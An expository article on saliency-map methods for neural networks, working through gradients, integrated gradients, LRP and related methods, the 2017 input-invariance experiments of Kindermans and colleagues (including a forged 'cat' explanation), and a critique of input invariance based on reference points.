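# Input invariance and the manipulation of saliency explanations

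## Saliency maps and what they claim to show

A saliency map gives each part of an input a score for how important it was to one prediction of a neural network. A map of a photograph has one score per pixel, and software usually draws the scores as a heatmap, often with red for pixels that count in favour of the predicted class and blue for pixels that count against it. A map of a text has one score per word, as in *What is relevant in a text document?* There are dozens of procedures for computing the scores, called saliency methods. People want these maps because a modern network has too many parameters for anyone to follow a prediction by reading them. In 2017, researchers showed that one can add a constant to every input, cancel it inside the network, and get a different map for the same prediction. Whether that counts against the maps depends on what the scores should measure.

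Saliency maps have been applied in medicine. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, computed maps for a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The high scores fell on a few pixels that seemed to be lesions, and they suggested that specialists could consult such maps in borderline cases. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* describes similar heatmaps for classifiers of tissue images. Engineers also use maps to find faults. In a chemistry network, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several atoms in one molecule had identical scores despite having different neighbours, and they traced this to a flaw in the architecture. In a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, the name "charles" pushed the prediction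 towards yes-or-no questions. This is a small example of a more general worry about bias. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, recall a classifier that separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

All of these uses assume that the map describes the network correctly. This is hard to check because test sets don't include the correct importance of each pixel to a particular network. One substitute is to have a person draw a box around the object and check whether most of the map's score falls inside it. But a network may well rely on context. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, where some of the score falls on the leaf. Comparing the map with the box can't show whether the network really uses the leaf or the method is at fault. Another substitute is to alter the highest-scoring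 pixels and see how far the prediction falls. But the prediction may fall only because the altered image looks like nothing in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that distinguished a fault in the method from a fault in the model or from the side effects of altering the data.

Wang and colleagues also point out that an image with 50,000 pixels has 50,000 unknown scores and only one prediction to constrain them. Different methods choose these scores differently. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean that both put the features in the same order). Sarpong and Commey hold that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting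 maps is correct until one has said which properties a map should have. Stating those properties requires the formulas.

### The gradient map and saturation

A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, arranged in successive layers. Neuron $j$ multiplies each incoming value $x_i$ by a weight $w_{ij}$, sums the products and a constant $b_j$ called the bias term, and applies a fixed function to the total. In image networks that function is typically the rectified linear unit, ReLU$(z) = \max(0, z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer produces one score for each class. Below, $f(x)$ is the score of the class in question for the input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$.

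Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began from the case where $f$ is linear, that is, a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The size of a pixel's weight is then a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any given image one can approximate it by a linear function, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives of the score. This gives the gradient map:

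$$M_i(x) = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The score of pixel $i$ is the rate at which the output changes when that pixel changes slightly and all others stay fixed. A colour pixel has three values, and Simonyan and colleagues took the largest of the three resulting scores. One backward pass through the network yields the whole map. They also used the maps to locate objects in a 2013 competition, with an error of 46.4 per cent against 29.9 per cent for the winner. Their network had been trained only on image labels, without object positions, so gradient maps carry some information about where an object is.

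They also have a blind spot, which a network with a single input is enough to show. Sundararajan and colleagues use

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

The output is 0 at $x = 0$, rises linearly to 1 at $x = 1$, and stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x = 2$ the function is flat, so its derivative is zero and the gradient map assigns the input zero importance. Yet changing the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. This is usually called saturation, which means that a feature has moved the output to its limit and the output no longer responds to it.

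Sundararajan and colleagues regard this as a serious defect. They require that a feature get a nonzero score whenever an input and a reference point differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. The requirement is plausible for assigning credit, but less so for predicting the effect of a small change to the input, since at $x = 2$ such a change does not affect the output and zero is the right answer.

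### Dividing up the output

The simplest attempt to assign credit is to multiply the gradient by the input:

$$A_i(x) = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model this is the feature's weight times its value, which is exactly the amount the feature adds to the total. In a deep network it is an approximation. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the feature were set to zero. In the saturation example the estimate is poor, because $2 \times 0$ is still zero. Multiplying by the input also gives a score of 0 to any feature whose value is 0. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a black ball on a white background. If the image format codes black as 0, every pixel of the ball gets a score of 0, however much the network depends on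 the ball. The multiplied maps look sharper, but some of that sharpness may come from the edges in the photograph.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with saturation by looking at more than one point. The user picks a reference point $x'$, such as an all-black image, and the method averages the gradient along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

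In the example, suppose the reference point is 0 and the input is 2. The gradient is 1 between 0 and 1, and 0 between 1 and 2, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives the input a score of 1, which equals the output's full rise from 0 to 1. For a real network, a sum approximates the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5 per cent.

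It is no accident that the score came out as 1. Integrated gradients satisfies a requirement called completeness, which says that the scores of all features must add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the reference point:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since the small changes in $f$ along a path add up to the change in $f$ from one end to the other. For methods with no explicit reference point, completeness means that the scores add up to $f(x)$ itself. In both cases, the scores must account for the whole output, and no feature may receive credit for something that did not happen.

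Completeness does not determine how the total is divided among the features, since any other path from $x'$ to $x$ also produces scores with the right total. Suppose $f$ returns the smaller of two inputs, the reference point is $(0, 0)$ and the input is $(1, 3)$. Integrated gradients gives the whole output of 1 to the first input. A method from economics, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over both orders, gives each of them 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss this case and concede that preferring one result to the other seems somewhat subjective. They argued, though, that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable features alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they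 give four new sets of conditions that each single out integrated gradients within a class of methods. The choice of reference point is also still disputed.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, takes a different route to the same goal. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start at the output and treat its value $f(x)$ as a stock of "relevance". Each neuron then hands its relevance back to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them supplied, until the relevance reaches the pixels. With $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ for the amount that neuron $i$ supplies to neuron $j$, the basic rule is:

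$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j$$

A neuron without a bias term that receives 3 from one source and 1 from another passes three quarters of its relevance to the first and one quarter to the second. The total relevance then stays the same from layer to layer, which is completeness again. Bias terms change this total, because each absorbs a share $b_j / z_j$ of its neuron's relevance that never reaches the pixels. In practice the rule also needs a small number $\varepsilon$ in the denominator to keep the fractions from becoming very large when $z_j$ is close to zero.

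Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that LRP with this rule gives the same result as gradient times input, apart from the effect of $\varepsilon$, in a network whose only non-linear function is ReLU. The proof relies on the ratio of a ReLU neuron's output to its input being equal to its slope. Both are 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive. LRP with this rule therefore also gives the input a score of zero in the saturation example, and the bias term of the output absorbs the whole 1. The equivalence does not extend to the other rules Bach and colleagues offer, such as one that handles positive and negative amounts separately.

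### Averaged and modified gradients

Raw gradient maps of photographs tend to look noisy, with high scores on scattered pixels. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivative fluctuates over distances too small for a person to see. To illustrate this they followed a single pixel along a short line between two images that look identical, and its partial derivatives changed considerably on the way although the network classified every image on the line correctly. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, makes $n$ copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and averages the maps:

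$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. Smilkov and colleagues got the clearest maps with noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They judged the maps by eye because they had no correct map for comparison, and a cleaner map does not necessarily show more accurately what the network does. Modest noise also does not fix saturation. In the example above, with $x = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, only about one noisy copy in 44 falls on the sloping part of the function, and the average gradient is about 0.02.

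Guided backpropagation computes the gradient backwards through the network but, at every ReLU, sets the signal to zero if it is negative or if the neuron was inactive. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, which has a coarse grid for each pattern it detects. It multiplies each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, adds the results, and sets negative values to zero.

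### Sensitivity and contribution

These formulas reflect two different ideas of importance. The sensitivity of the output to a feature is how much the output changes when that feature changes slightly. The contribution of a feature is the part of the output, relative to a reference point, that can be attributed to that feature. Gradient maps and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity, while integrated gradients, LRP and gradient times input are meant to measure contribution.

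Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference between local and global attribution with a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. Suppose the person puts 1,000 euros into $x_1$ and 50 into $x_2$. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so an extra euro is much better invested in $x_2$. The contributions, relative to having invested nothing, are 1,050 and 500, so most of the predicted capital comes from $x_1$. Both statements are true, but a heatmap of one set of numbers misleads a reader who takes it for the other.

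*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) gives an example of this. Its function equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. With a reference point of $(0,0)$, integrated gradients gives the scores $(10, 6)$ at the input $(4, 4)$ but $(2.5, 3.5)$ at $(1.5, 1.5)$. Srinivas and Fleuret find this counter-intuitive, because the same linear formula applies at both inputs and the output is three times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$.

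It is worth asking whether the scores are really at fault. A small ReLU network computes the same values in both regions:

$$x_1 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) + 3x_2 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1)$$

Each input has its own terms here, so its contribution is the sum of those terms. At $(1.5, 1.5)$, the terms with $x_1$ sum to 2.5 and those with $x_2$ to 3.5, which are the scores that integrated gradients gives. These scores are correct as contributions and mislead only a reader who expects sensitivities.

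Srinivas and Fleuret prove that no saliency map can always satisfy completeness and also stay constant throughout each region where the network is linear. This is true even of a loose form of completeness, which only requires that one can recover the output from the map and the input. The two properties conflict because a linear function of $d$ inputs has $d + 1$ parameters ($d$ weights and a constant), while a map has only $d$ scores. They therefore propose to score the bias terms too. In the saturation example, their method assigns the entire output of 1 to a bias term, whereas integrated gradients assigns it to the input.

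### Implementation invariance

Completeness concerns the scores for one network, but Sundararajan and colleagues also propose a condition that compares two, called implementation invariance. They call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for every input, whatever their internal structure, and they require a method to give such networks identical scores. They argue that explaining an output means assigning credit for it to the input features, and that the wiring in between plays no part in this. They also point out that if several settings of the weights produce the same function, training may end at any of them, and an explanation should not depend on which.

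A derivative depends only on the function, so gradient maps, gradient times input and integrated gradients all meet the condition. DeepLIFT does not. This method, from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, also passes credit backwards, but it replaces the slope at each neuron by a ratio of differences: how far the neuron's output has moved from its value at the reference point, divided by how far its input has moved. Sundararajan and colleagues test it on these two networks:

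$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$
$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The networks differ only in the layer where they subtract 1. Their inner expressions differ when $x_1$ is below 1, but both outputs are then 0, so the networks are equivalent. At the input $(3, 1)$, both return 1. As the input moves from the reference point $(0, 0)$ to $(3, 1)$, the sum inside the outer ReLU of $f$ rises from −1 to 1, while the output rises only from 0 to 1. DeepLIFT therefore halves each input's contribution to the sum and gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5. In $g$, the sum and the output both rise from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT counts each contribution in full and gives scores of 2 and −1. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

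Sundararajan and colleagues say that LRP fails in the same way, but this depends on how the rule treats the bias terms. If it leaves them out of the denominator, the scores match those of DeepLIFT and differ between $f$ and $g$. If it includes them, as in the formula given earlier, LRP reduces to gradient times input and yields 3 and −1 for both networks. LRP then satisfies implementation invariance but not completeness, since 3 and −1 do not add up to 1.

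Implementation invariance applies only to networks that return equal outputs for the same input. If someone adds a constant to every input and adjusts a network's biases to cancel it, the new network gives the same output as the original for each image. But the two networks receive different input values for that image, so implementation invariance does not determine whether their saliency maps should agree.

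## Input invariance and the constant-shift experiment

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues at Google Brain and the Technical University of Berlin argued in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2017) that the two maps should agree. They proposed input invariance, the requirement that a saliency method "mirror the sensitivity of the model with ...". A change to the input should change the map if, and only if, it changes the predictions. The 2017 experiments test only constant shifts, which add the same fixed vector to every input, and only in cases where the predictions stay the same.

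Constant shifts are routine. Image files typically store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which programmers convert before training. Some divide by 255 to get values between 0 and 1. Others also subtract the average image of the training set, so that the values lie around zero. Few people would call this choice part of what a network has learned about tumours or handwriting. But if the saliency map depends on it, two hospitals could run networks that always agree on the diagnosis and still see different parts of the same scan highlighted.

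### Cancelling the shift with the biases

Let $m$ be the fixed vector, with one entry for each pixel. A neuron in the first layer with weights $w$ and bias $b$ computes the total $w \cdot x + b$ and passes it to its ReLU. Now add $m$ to every input and change the neuron's bias to

$$b' = b - w \cdot m.$$

The neuron's new total is

$$w \cdot (x + m) + b' = w \cdot x + w \cdot m + b - w \cdot m = w \cdot x + b,$$

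which is the old total. Each neuron in the first layer needs its own correction, because each has its own weights. The later layers then receive exactly the values they received before, and nothing in them has to change. With $f$ for the original network and $f'$ for the network with the new biases,

$$f'(x + m) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

The gradients agree as well. Differentiating both sides with respect to pixel $i$ gives

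$$\frac{\partial f'}{\partial x_i}(x + m) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x),$$

since adding a constant to a pixel does not affect how fast the output changes with it. Making a pixel slightly brighter has the same effect in both networks.

Kindermans and colleagues describe the shift as having no effect on the model, which is slightly imprecise. Feeding the shifted image to the original network usually changes the output, and the new biases are needed to restore it. The test therefore compares two networks, each with its own version of the image, whereas later attacks change only the image and keep the same network.

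### A network with two pixels

A network small enough to check by hand shows what goes wrong. Take $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2$, with no bias, and an image of two pixels in which 0 is black and 1 is white. At the image $(1, 0)$ the output is 2. Now subtract 1 from every pixel, so that $m = (-1, -1)$, black becomes −1 and white becomes 0. The image becomes $(0, -1)$ and the new bias is

$$b' = 0 - \big(2 \cdot (-1) + 1 \cdot (-1)\big) = 3.$$

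The output is $2 \cdot 0 + (-1) + 3 = 2$, as before, and the gradient is $(2, 1)$ in both networks.

Gradient times input, however, gives $(2, 0)$ in the original network and $(0, -1)$ in the shifted one. According to the original map, the white pixel accounts for the entire output and the black pixel for none of it. According to the shifted map, the white pixel contributes nothing and the black pixel counts against the class. The picture and the prediction are the same in both cases. The formula shows where the difference comes from:

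$$(x_i + m_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) + m_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

The biases cancel the shift inside the network, but gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the raw pixel values, which still include the shift. The new map is therefore the old map plus the gradient times the shift.

Integrated gradients with a fixed reference point of $(0, 0)$ has the same problem. The network is linear, so the average gradient along any path is $(2, 1)$. Multiplying each component by the image's difference from the reference point gives $(2, 0)$ in the original network and $(0, -1)$ in the shifted one. Completeness holds in both networks. The original output rises from 0 at the reference point to 2 at the image, and the scores add up to 2. The shifted network's output falls from 3 to 2, and the scores add up to −1. Checking the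 scores' total would therefore not reveal that anything had changed.

The shift does change the meaning of the reference point. The numbers $(0, 0)$ stand for a black image in the original coding and for a white image in the shifted one. Running integrated gradients on the original network with the white image $(1, 1)$ as reference point also gives $(0, -1)$. For every network, linear or not, a zero reference point in the shifted network gives the same map as the reference point $-m$ in the original.

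Suppose instead that the reference point is an image filled with the darkest value in the data. That value is 0 in the original coding and −1 in the shifted one. The difference between $(0, -1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ is $(1, 0)$, and the scores are again $(2, 0)$. The same argument applies to a deep network. The image and the reference point both move by $m$, so the difference between them doesn't change, and every point on the line between them has the same gradient as the corresponding point in the original network.

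### The experiment on handwritten digits

Kindermans and colleagues ran the comparison on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, with white strokes on a black background. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons for 10 passes through the training data, using images coded from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, which gives images coded from −1 to 0, and built the other network by correcting the first network's biases for this shift. A neuron's new bias is its old bias plus the sum of its weights. Both networks reach an accuracy of 98.3 per cent. This is below the best results on MNIST, but the derivation does not depend on how accurate the network is.

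The paper calls its network convolutional, the usual type for images, but the network it describes is a multi-layer perceptron, in which every first-layer neuron has a separate weight for every pixel. The difference matters because the correction is harder to make in a convolutional network, where a small filter slides across the image and uses the same bias at every position. Subtracting 1 from every pixel changes the filter's total by the same amount everywhere except at the edges, where many networks pad the image with zeros that are not shifted. If the shift varies from pixel to pixel, the total changes by different amounts at different positions, and in general no single bias can cancel that. The construction still works if each position gets its own bias, or if an extra step subtracts the shift before the first layer.

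Kindermans and colleagues compared the two networks' heatmaps side by side, by eye, and report no similarity score. This hardly matters for most of the methods, since one can tell from the formulas whether the maps are equal. But the paper gives no measure of how much two maps differ, or of how many of the highest-scoring pixels they share.

The results with the uniform shift of −1 were as follows. PatternNet and PatternAttribution are two methods from earlier work by Kindermans and others.

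| Method | Same map in both networks? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | Yes | The gradients are equal at corresponding images |
| Guided backpropagation | Yes | The weights are equal and the same neurons are active |
| PatternNet | Yes | It uses patterns in how the pixels vary, which a constant does not change |
| Gradient times input | No | It multiplies by the shifted pixel values |
| Integrated gradients, zero reference point | No | Zero means black in one coding and white in the other |
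| Integrated gradients, black reference point | Yes | The darkest value moves with the shift |
| LRP, basic rule | No | It divides relevance in proportion to weight times pixel value |
| PatternAttribution | Yes | It replaces the pixel values by the pattern of variation |
| SmoothGrad | Depends | It has the same result as the method whose maps it averages |

Gradient times input fails on MNIST because shifting the pixel coding moves the scores from the digit to its background. In the original coding, the background is 0, so every background pixel scores 0 and the map lies entirely on the strokes of the digit. In the shifted coding, the fully white parts of the strokes are 0 and score 0, while each black background pixel scores minus its gradient. The black ball that Smilkov and colleagues described also scored 0 because its pixels were coded as 0.

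Kindermans and colleagues write that the gradient map, guided backpropagation and PatternNet pass because the two networks have equal weights. They add the caveat that these methods would fail for networks with different weights, even if the predictions were identical for every input. This can't be right for the gradient map, which satisfies implementation invariance. The caveat can apply to guided backpropagation, which changes the signal at individual neurons and so depends on how the network is built.

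### LRP and PatternAttribution

Kindermans and colleagues treat LRP and PatternAttribution as two versions of one method, deep Taylor decomposition. Like LRP, it passes the output back from layer to layer, but it gives every neuron a reference point of its own, called a root point. If a neuron has relevance $R$, input $x$ and root point $x_0$, then its input $i$ receives

$$R_i = \frac{w_i\,(x_i - x_{0,i})}{w \cdot x}\,R.$$

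With a root point of zero, this becomes the basic rule of LRP, without the bias in the denominator. In the two-pixel example, the rule assigns $(2, 0)$ in the original network. In the shifted network, $w \cdot x$ is −1 and the weighted pixels are 0 and −1, so the black pixel receives the whole output of 2 and the map is $(0, 2)$. If the denominator includes the bias, the shifted map is $(0, -1)$, as for gradient times input. Both versions of LRP fail input invariance, but they give the black pixel scores of opposite sign.

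PatternAttribution picks a root point that depends on the data:

$$x_0 = x - a\,(w \cdot x), \qquad a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[x, y]}{w \cdot \mathrm{cov}[x, y]}.$$

Here $y$ is the neuron's output and $\mathrm{cov}[x, y]$ is the covariance of each pixel with that output across the training set. It is large for pixels that tend to be bright when the output is high. Substituting this root point into the rule makes $w \cdot x$ cancel, and what remains is

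$$R_i = w_i\,a_i\,R.$$

The pixel values no longer appear in the expression. Covariance depends on how far quantities are from their averages, and adding a constant to every image shifts a pixel and its average by the same amount. Therefore $a$ and the map stay the same.

Suppose the pixels in the two-pixel example vary independently and with equal variance across the data. Their covariances with the output are then in the ratio 2 to 1, which gives $a = (0.4, 0.2)$. Each pixel's share is its weight times its entry in $a$, so the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and the scores are $(1.6, 0.4)$ in both codings. The drawback of this stability is that the black pixel gets a score of 0.4 here, and would get the same share of the output if it were white. In a single linear neuron, PatternAttribution divides the output in the same proportions for every image. In a deep network, the map's shape varies between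 images, but only because different neurons are active. This may not satisfy someone who wants to know what a particular pixel value contributed.

For a neuron followed by a ReLU, the paper gives a modified formula, in which $a$ is proportional to

$$E_+[x\,y] - E_+[x]\,E[y].$$

$E_+$ is the average over inputs for which $y$ is positive, and $E$ is the average over all inputs. As printed, this expression is not exactly invariant, because adding $m$ to $x$ adds $m\,(E_+[y] - E[y])$ to it, and the two averages of $y$ usually differ. Using $E_+[y]$ in the last term would remove the discrepancy. Kindermans and colleagues report that the PatternAttribution maps were identical. Either the difference was too small to see or their code computed the averages differently, and a similarity score would have helped to tell which.

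SmoothGrad averages another method's maps over noisy copies of the image. If both networks get the same noise, each copy in the shifted network differs from its counterpart by exactly $m$, so if the underlying method gives equal maps for each pair, the averages are equal too. If the method carries the shift into its scores, averaging does not remove it, because the shift is the same in every copy. In the experiment, SmoothGrad passed when applied to gradients, guided backpropagation, PatternAttribution and integrated gradients with a black reference point, but failed with gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with a zero reference point.

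### The checkerboard and the cat

Integrated gradients with a black reference point gave the same map after the uniform shift because the darkest value moved down with all the others. To stop the values from moving together, Kindermans and colleagues used a checkerboard image as $m$, which the derivation allows because it does not require $m$ to have equal entries. After they added the checkerboard to every digit and corrected the biases, it appeared in the maps from gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with either reference point. PatternAttribution again gave the same map as before the shift.

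The two-pixel network shows why the black reference point no longer works. Subtracting 1 from the first pixel only gives $m = (-1, 0)$. The image $(1, 0)$ becomes $(0, 0)$, the new bias is 2 and the output is still 2. The first pixel now ranges from −1 to 0 across the data, and the second from 0 to 1. The darkest value anywhere is −1, so the "black" reference point is $(-1, -1)$, although a black image is now $(-1, 0)$. Integrated gradients therefore gives $(2, 1)$ instead of $(2, 0)$, and the second pixel, which is black, gets a score of 1. This happens because the paper takes a single minimum over the whole dataset. A separate minimum for each pixel would have moved with the shift.

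The last experiment starts from a map and works backwards to the shift. Kindermans and colleagues drew a cat by hand and asked which shift would make gradient times input produce that drawing as the explanation for one chosen digit. Let $\hat{s}$ be the desired map. The shift must satisfy

$$(x_i + m_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) = \hat{s}_i,$$

and solving for $m_i$ gives

$$m_i = \frac{\hat{s}_i}{\partial f(x)/\partial x_i} - x_i.$$

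This works because the gradient does not depend on the shift. One can compute it once on the original network and treat it as known. In the two-pixel example, suppose the desired map is $(0, 3)$. The gradient is $(2, 1)$ and the image is $(1, 0)$, so the required shift is $(-1, 3)$. The shifted image is $(0, 3)$, the new bias is −1, the output is still 2, and gradient times input gives $(0, 3)$.

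The formula requires a very large shift for a pixel whose gradient is close to zero, and it can't assign any score to a pixel whose gradient is exactly zero. Kindermans and colleagues kept every entry of the shift between −0.3 and 0.3, because otherwise the map would have shown only the cat. In the example, this limit changes the shift to $(-0.3, 0.3)$ and the map to $(1.4, 0.3)$, a compromise between the original explanation and the forged one. The cat was still visible in the maps of gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with both reference points. Among the attribution methods, only PatternAttribution did not show it.

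They had solved for the shift using only gradient times input, but it affects other methods too. This follows for LRP because, as Ancona and colleagues proved, LRP is nearly equivalent to gradient times input for ReLU networks. Integrated gradients uses the average gradient along a path, so the cat appears to the extent that this average resembles the gradient at the digit. The shift fits only one digit exactly, because every image receives the same $m$ but gradients differ between images. The paper does not measure how well the cat shows up for other images.

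The cat experiment goes further than the uniform shift by showing that a person who controls the preprocessing and the first-layer biases has some choice over what the explanation looks like. The predictions stay the same, so testing them would not expose the change. Kindermans and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who looked at the heatmap would notice a cat on top of a digit. They were more worried about sound and text, where a person can't easily see that a map is absurd, but they did not run experiments on either. They also did not try to forge a believable map, such as one that moves the scores from one plausible part of an image to another, which would be the more serious threat in a hospital.

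### Normalisation and the open questions

The choice of reference point matters even without any shift. Kindermans and colleagues ran integrated gradients and deep Taylor decomposition on photographs with the image classifier VGG16, using two reference points for each method, and the maps visibly differed. Sundararajan and colleagues had suggested a black image for image recognition and a vector of zeros for text. Kindermans and colleagues accept that a sensible choice depends on the task, but they object that neither method determines it. A user who does not understand what a reference point implies can easily misdescribe the network unintentionally.

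One remedy they discuss is to normalise the data in a way that undoes the shift. The simplest version subtracts from each pixel its average over the dataset. Adding $m$ to every image also adds $m$ to the average image, so the difference between an image and the average is the same in both codings. This would also remove the checkerboard and the cat, but only if the normalisation comes after the shift.

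Normalisation makes the maps consistent, but not necessarily correct. Suppose the average of both pixels in the two-pixel example is 0.5. After normalisation the image is $(0.5, -0.5)$ in either coding, and gradient times input gives $(1, -0.5)$ both times. The same method gave $(2, 0)$ for the original network. The results differ because subtracting the average is itself a constant shift, which only makes the average image the method's reference point. Kindermans and colleagues call normalisation far from a systematic treatment and expect it to fail under other transformations.

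Rescaling an input is a simple example of such a transformation, and it changes which methods pass. Suppose someone records the first input in centimetres instead of metres. Its value is then 100 times larger, and dividing its weight by 100 keeps the output the same. In the example, the gradient changes from $(2, 1)$ to $(0.02, 1)$, which reverses the ranking of the two features, while gradient times input stays at $(2, 0)$. If input invariance covers rescaling, the gradient map fails and gradient times input passes, the opposite of the result for shifts. The table above therefore ranks the methods only for shifts.

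Kindermans and colleagues claimed only to have shown that at least one transformation makes many methods attribute incorrectly, and they still considered saliency maps valuable for building intuition about a network. They presented input invariance as necessary for reliable attribution but left open which methods and reference points would satisfy it for all possible transformations. Critics have since disputed whether a method that fails the test has made an error.

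Kindermans submitted the preprint on 2 November 2017 and gave a talk that December at *Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning* (2017), a workshop at the machine learning conference NIPS. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2019) later published the work as a chapter in *Explainable AI*, a book that grew out of the workshop.

By then others were already citing the result in a stronger form. Alvarez-Melis (2018) wrote that a simple change to the input is enough to alter the maps of most saliency methods, and that the maps depend heavily on the reference point. The second claim is a fair summary, but the experiments don't support "most". Excluding SmoothGrad, the table lists eight methods or variants. Three of them fail under the uniform shift, and a fourth, integrated gradients with a black reference point, fails under the checkerboard shift. All four multiply by the distance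 between the input and a fixed point, which the user chooses or which, as in gradient times input and LRP, is zero by default.

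## Reference points, bias terms and the case against input invariance

The four methods failed because the shift moved the data but not the fixed point. Whether this is an error depends on an argument that Kindermans and colleagues do not spell out. It has two premises:

1. The original network and the shifted network do the same thing.
2. An explanation should depend only on what the network does.

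The first premise is true only in one sense, and the second is false for methods that measure contributions. If both were true, a method that gave the two networks different maps would have to be wrong about at least one of them.

### Same pictures, different numbers

In the two-pixel example, the original network computes $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2$. After the shift by −1, the new network computes $f'(x) = 2x_1 + x_2 + 3$. If both receive the numbers $(1, 0)$, the first returns 2 and the second returns 5, so implementation invariance doesn't apply. The outputs match only if each network receives the picture in its own coding. The first premise is therefore true only if we regard the networks as functions of pictures rather than of numbers.

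A doctor cares about pictures, so the first reading is reasonable. But a saliency method receives numbers, and these don't always reveal which picture they stand for. Take the shift $m = (-0.5, 1)$. The new bias is

$$b' = 0 - \big(2 \cdot (-0.5) + 1 \cdot 1\big) = 0,$$

so the "new" network is identical to the old one. The image $(1, 0)$, with a white pixel and a black one, becomes $(0.5, 1)$. In the original coding, the same numbers stand for a grey pixel and a white one. A method that receives only the network and the input can't distinguish these two cases and must return the same map for both. If the method also satisfies input invariance for every constant shift, this has to be the map it returns for $(1, 0)$. It must therefore give the white-and-black picture and the grey-and-white picture the same scores.

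This is fine for the gradient map, which gives $(2, 1)$ for every image because the sensitivities of a linear network don't depend on the image. But one would expect a black pixel and a white pixel to contribute different amounts. A contribution method needs further information, such as a reference point or statistics of the training data, to pass the test for every shift and still give the two pictures different explanations.

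### The same network can have several correct explanations

Sarpong and Commey give a short counterexample to the second premise. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ and take the input $(1, 1)$. With the reference point $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients gives each input a score of 1/2. With the reference point $(1, 0)$, it gives scores of $(0, 1)$, because only the second input differs from the reference. The network, the input and the output are the same in both cases. Neither set of scores is wrong, since the first explains the difference between $f(1,1)$ and $f(0,0)$, and the second explains the difference between $f(1,1)$ and $f(1,0)$.

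Choosing the reference point deliberately can be useful. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) discuss a model that has turned down a loan application. A high score on age doesn't help an applicant who wants to know what to do next. If the reference point has the same age as the applicant, age scores 0 and the method attributes the whole difference in the model's output to things the applicant can change, such as getting a high school diploma. Someone checking the model for age discrimination would need a reference point with a different age.

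A better second premise would be that an explanation of contributions should depend only on the network, the input and the comparison. The argument then requires equal maps only if both networks use the same comparison. They don't when the reference point is zero, because zero stands for black in one coding and white in the other. Each map is correct for its own comparison, so Kindermans and colleagues go too far when they call the result incorrect attribution.

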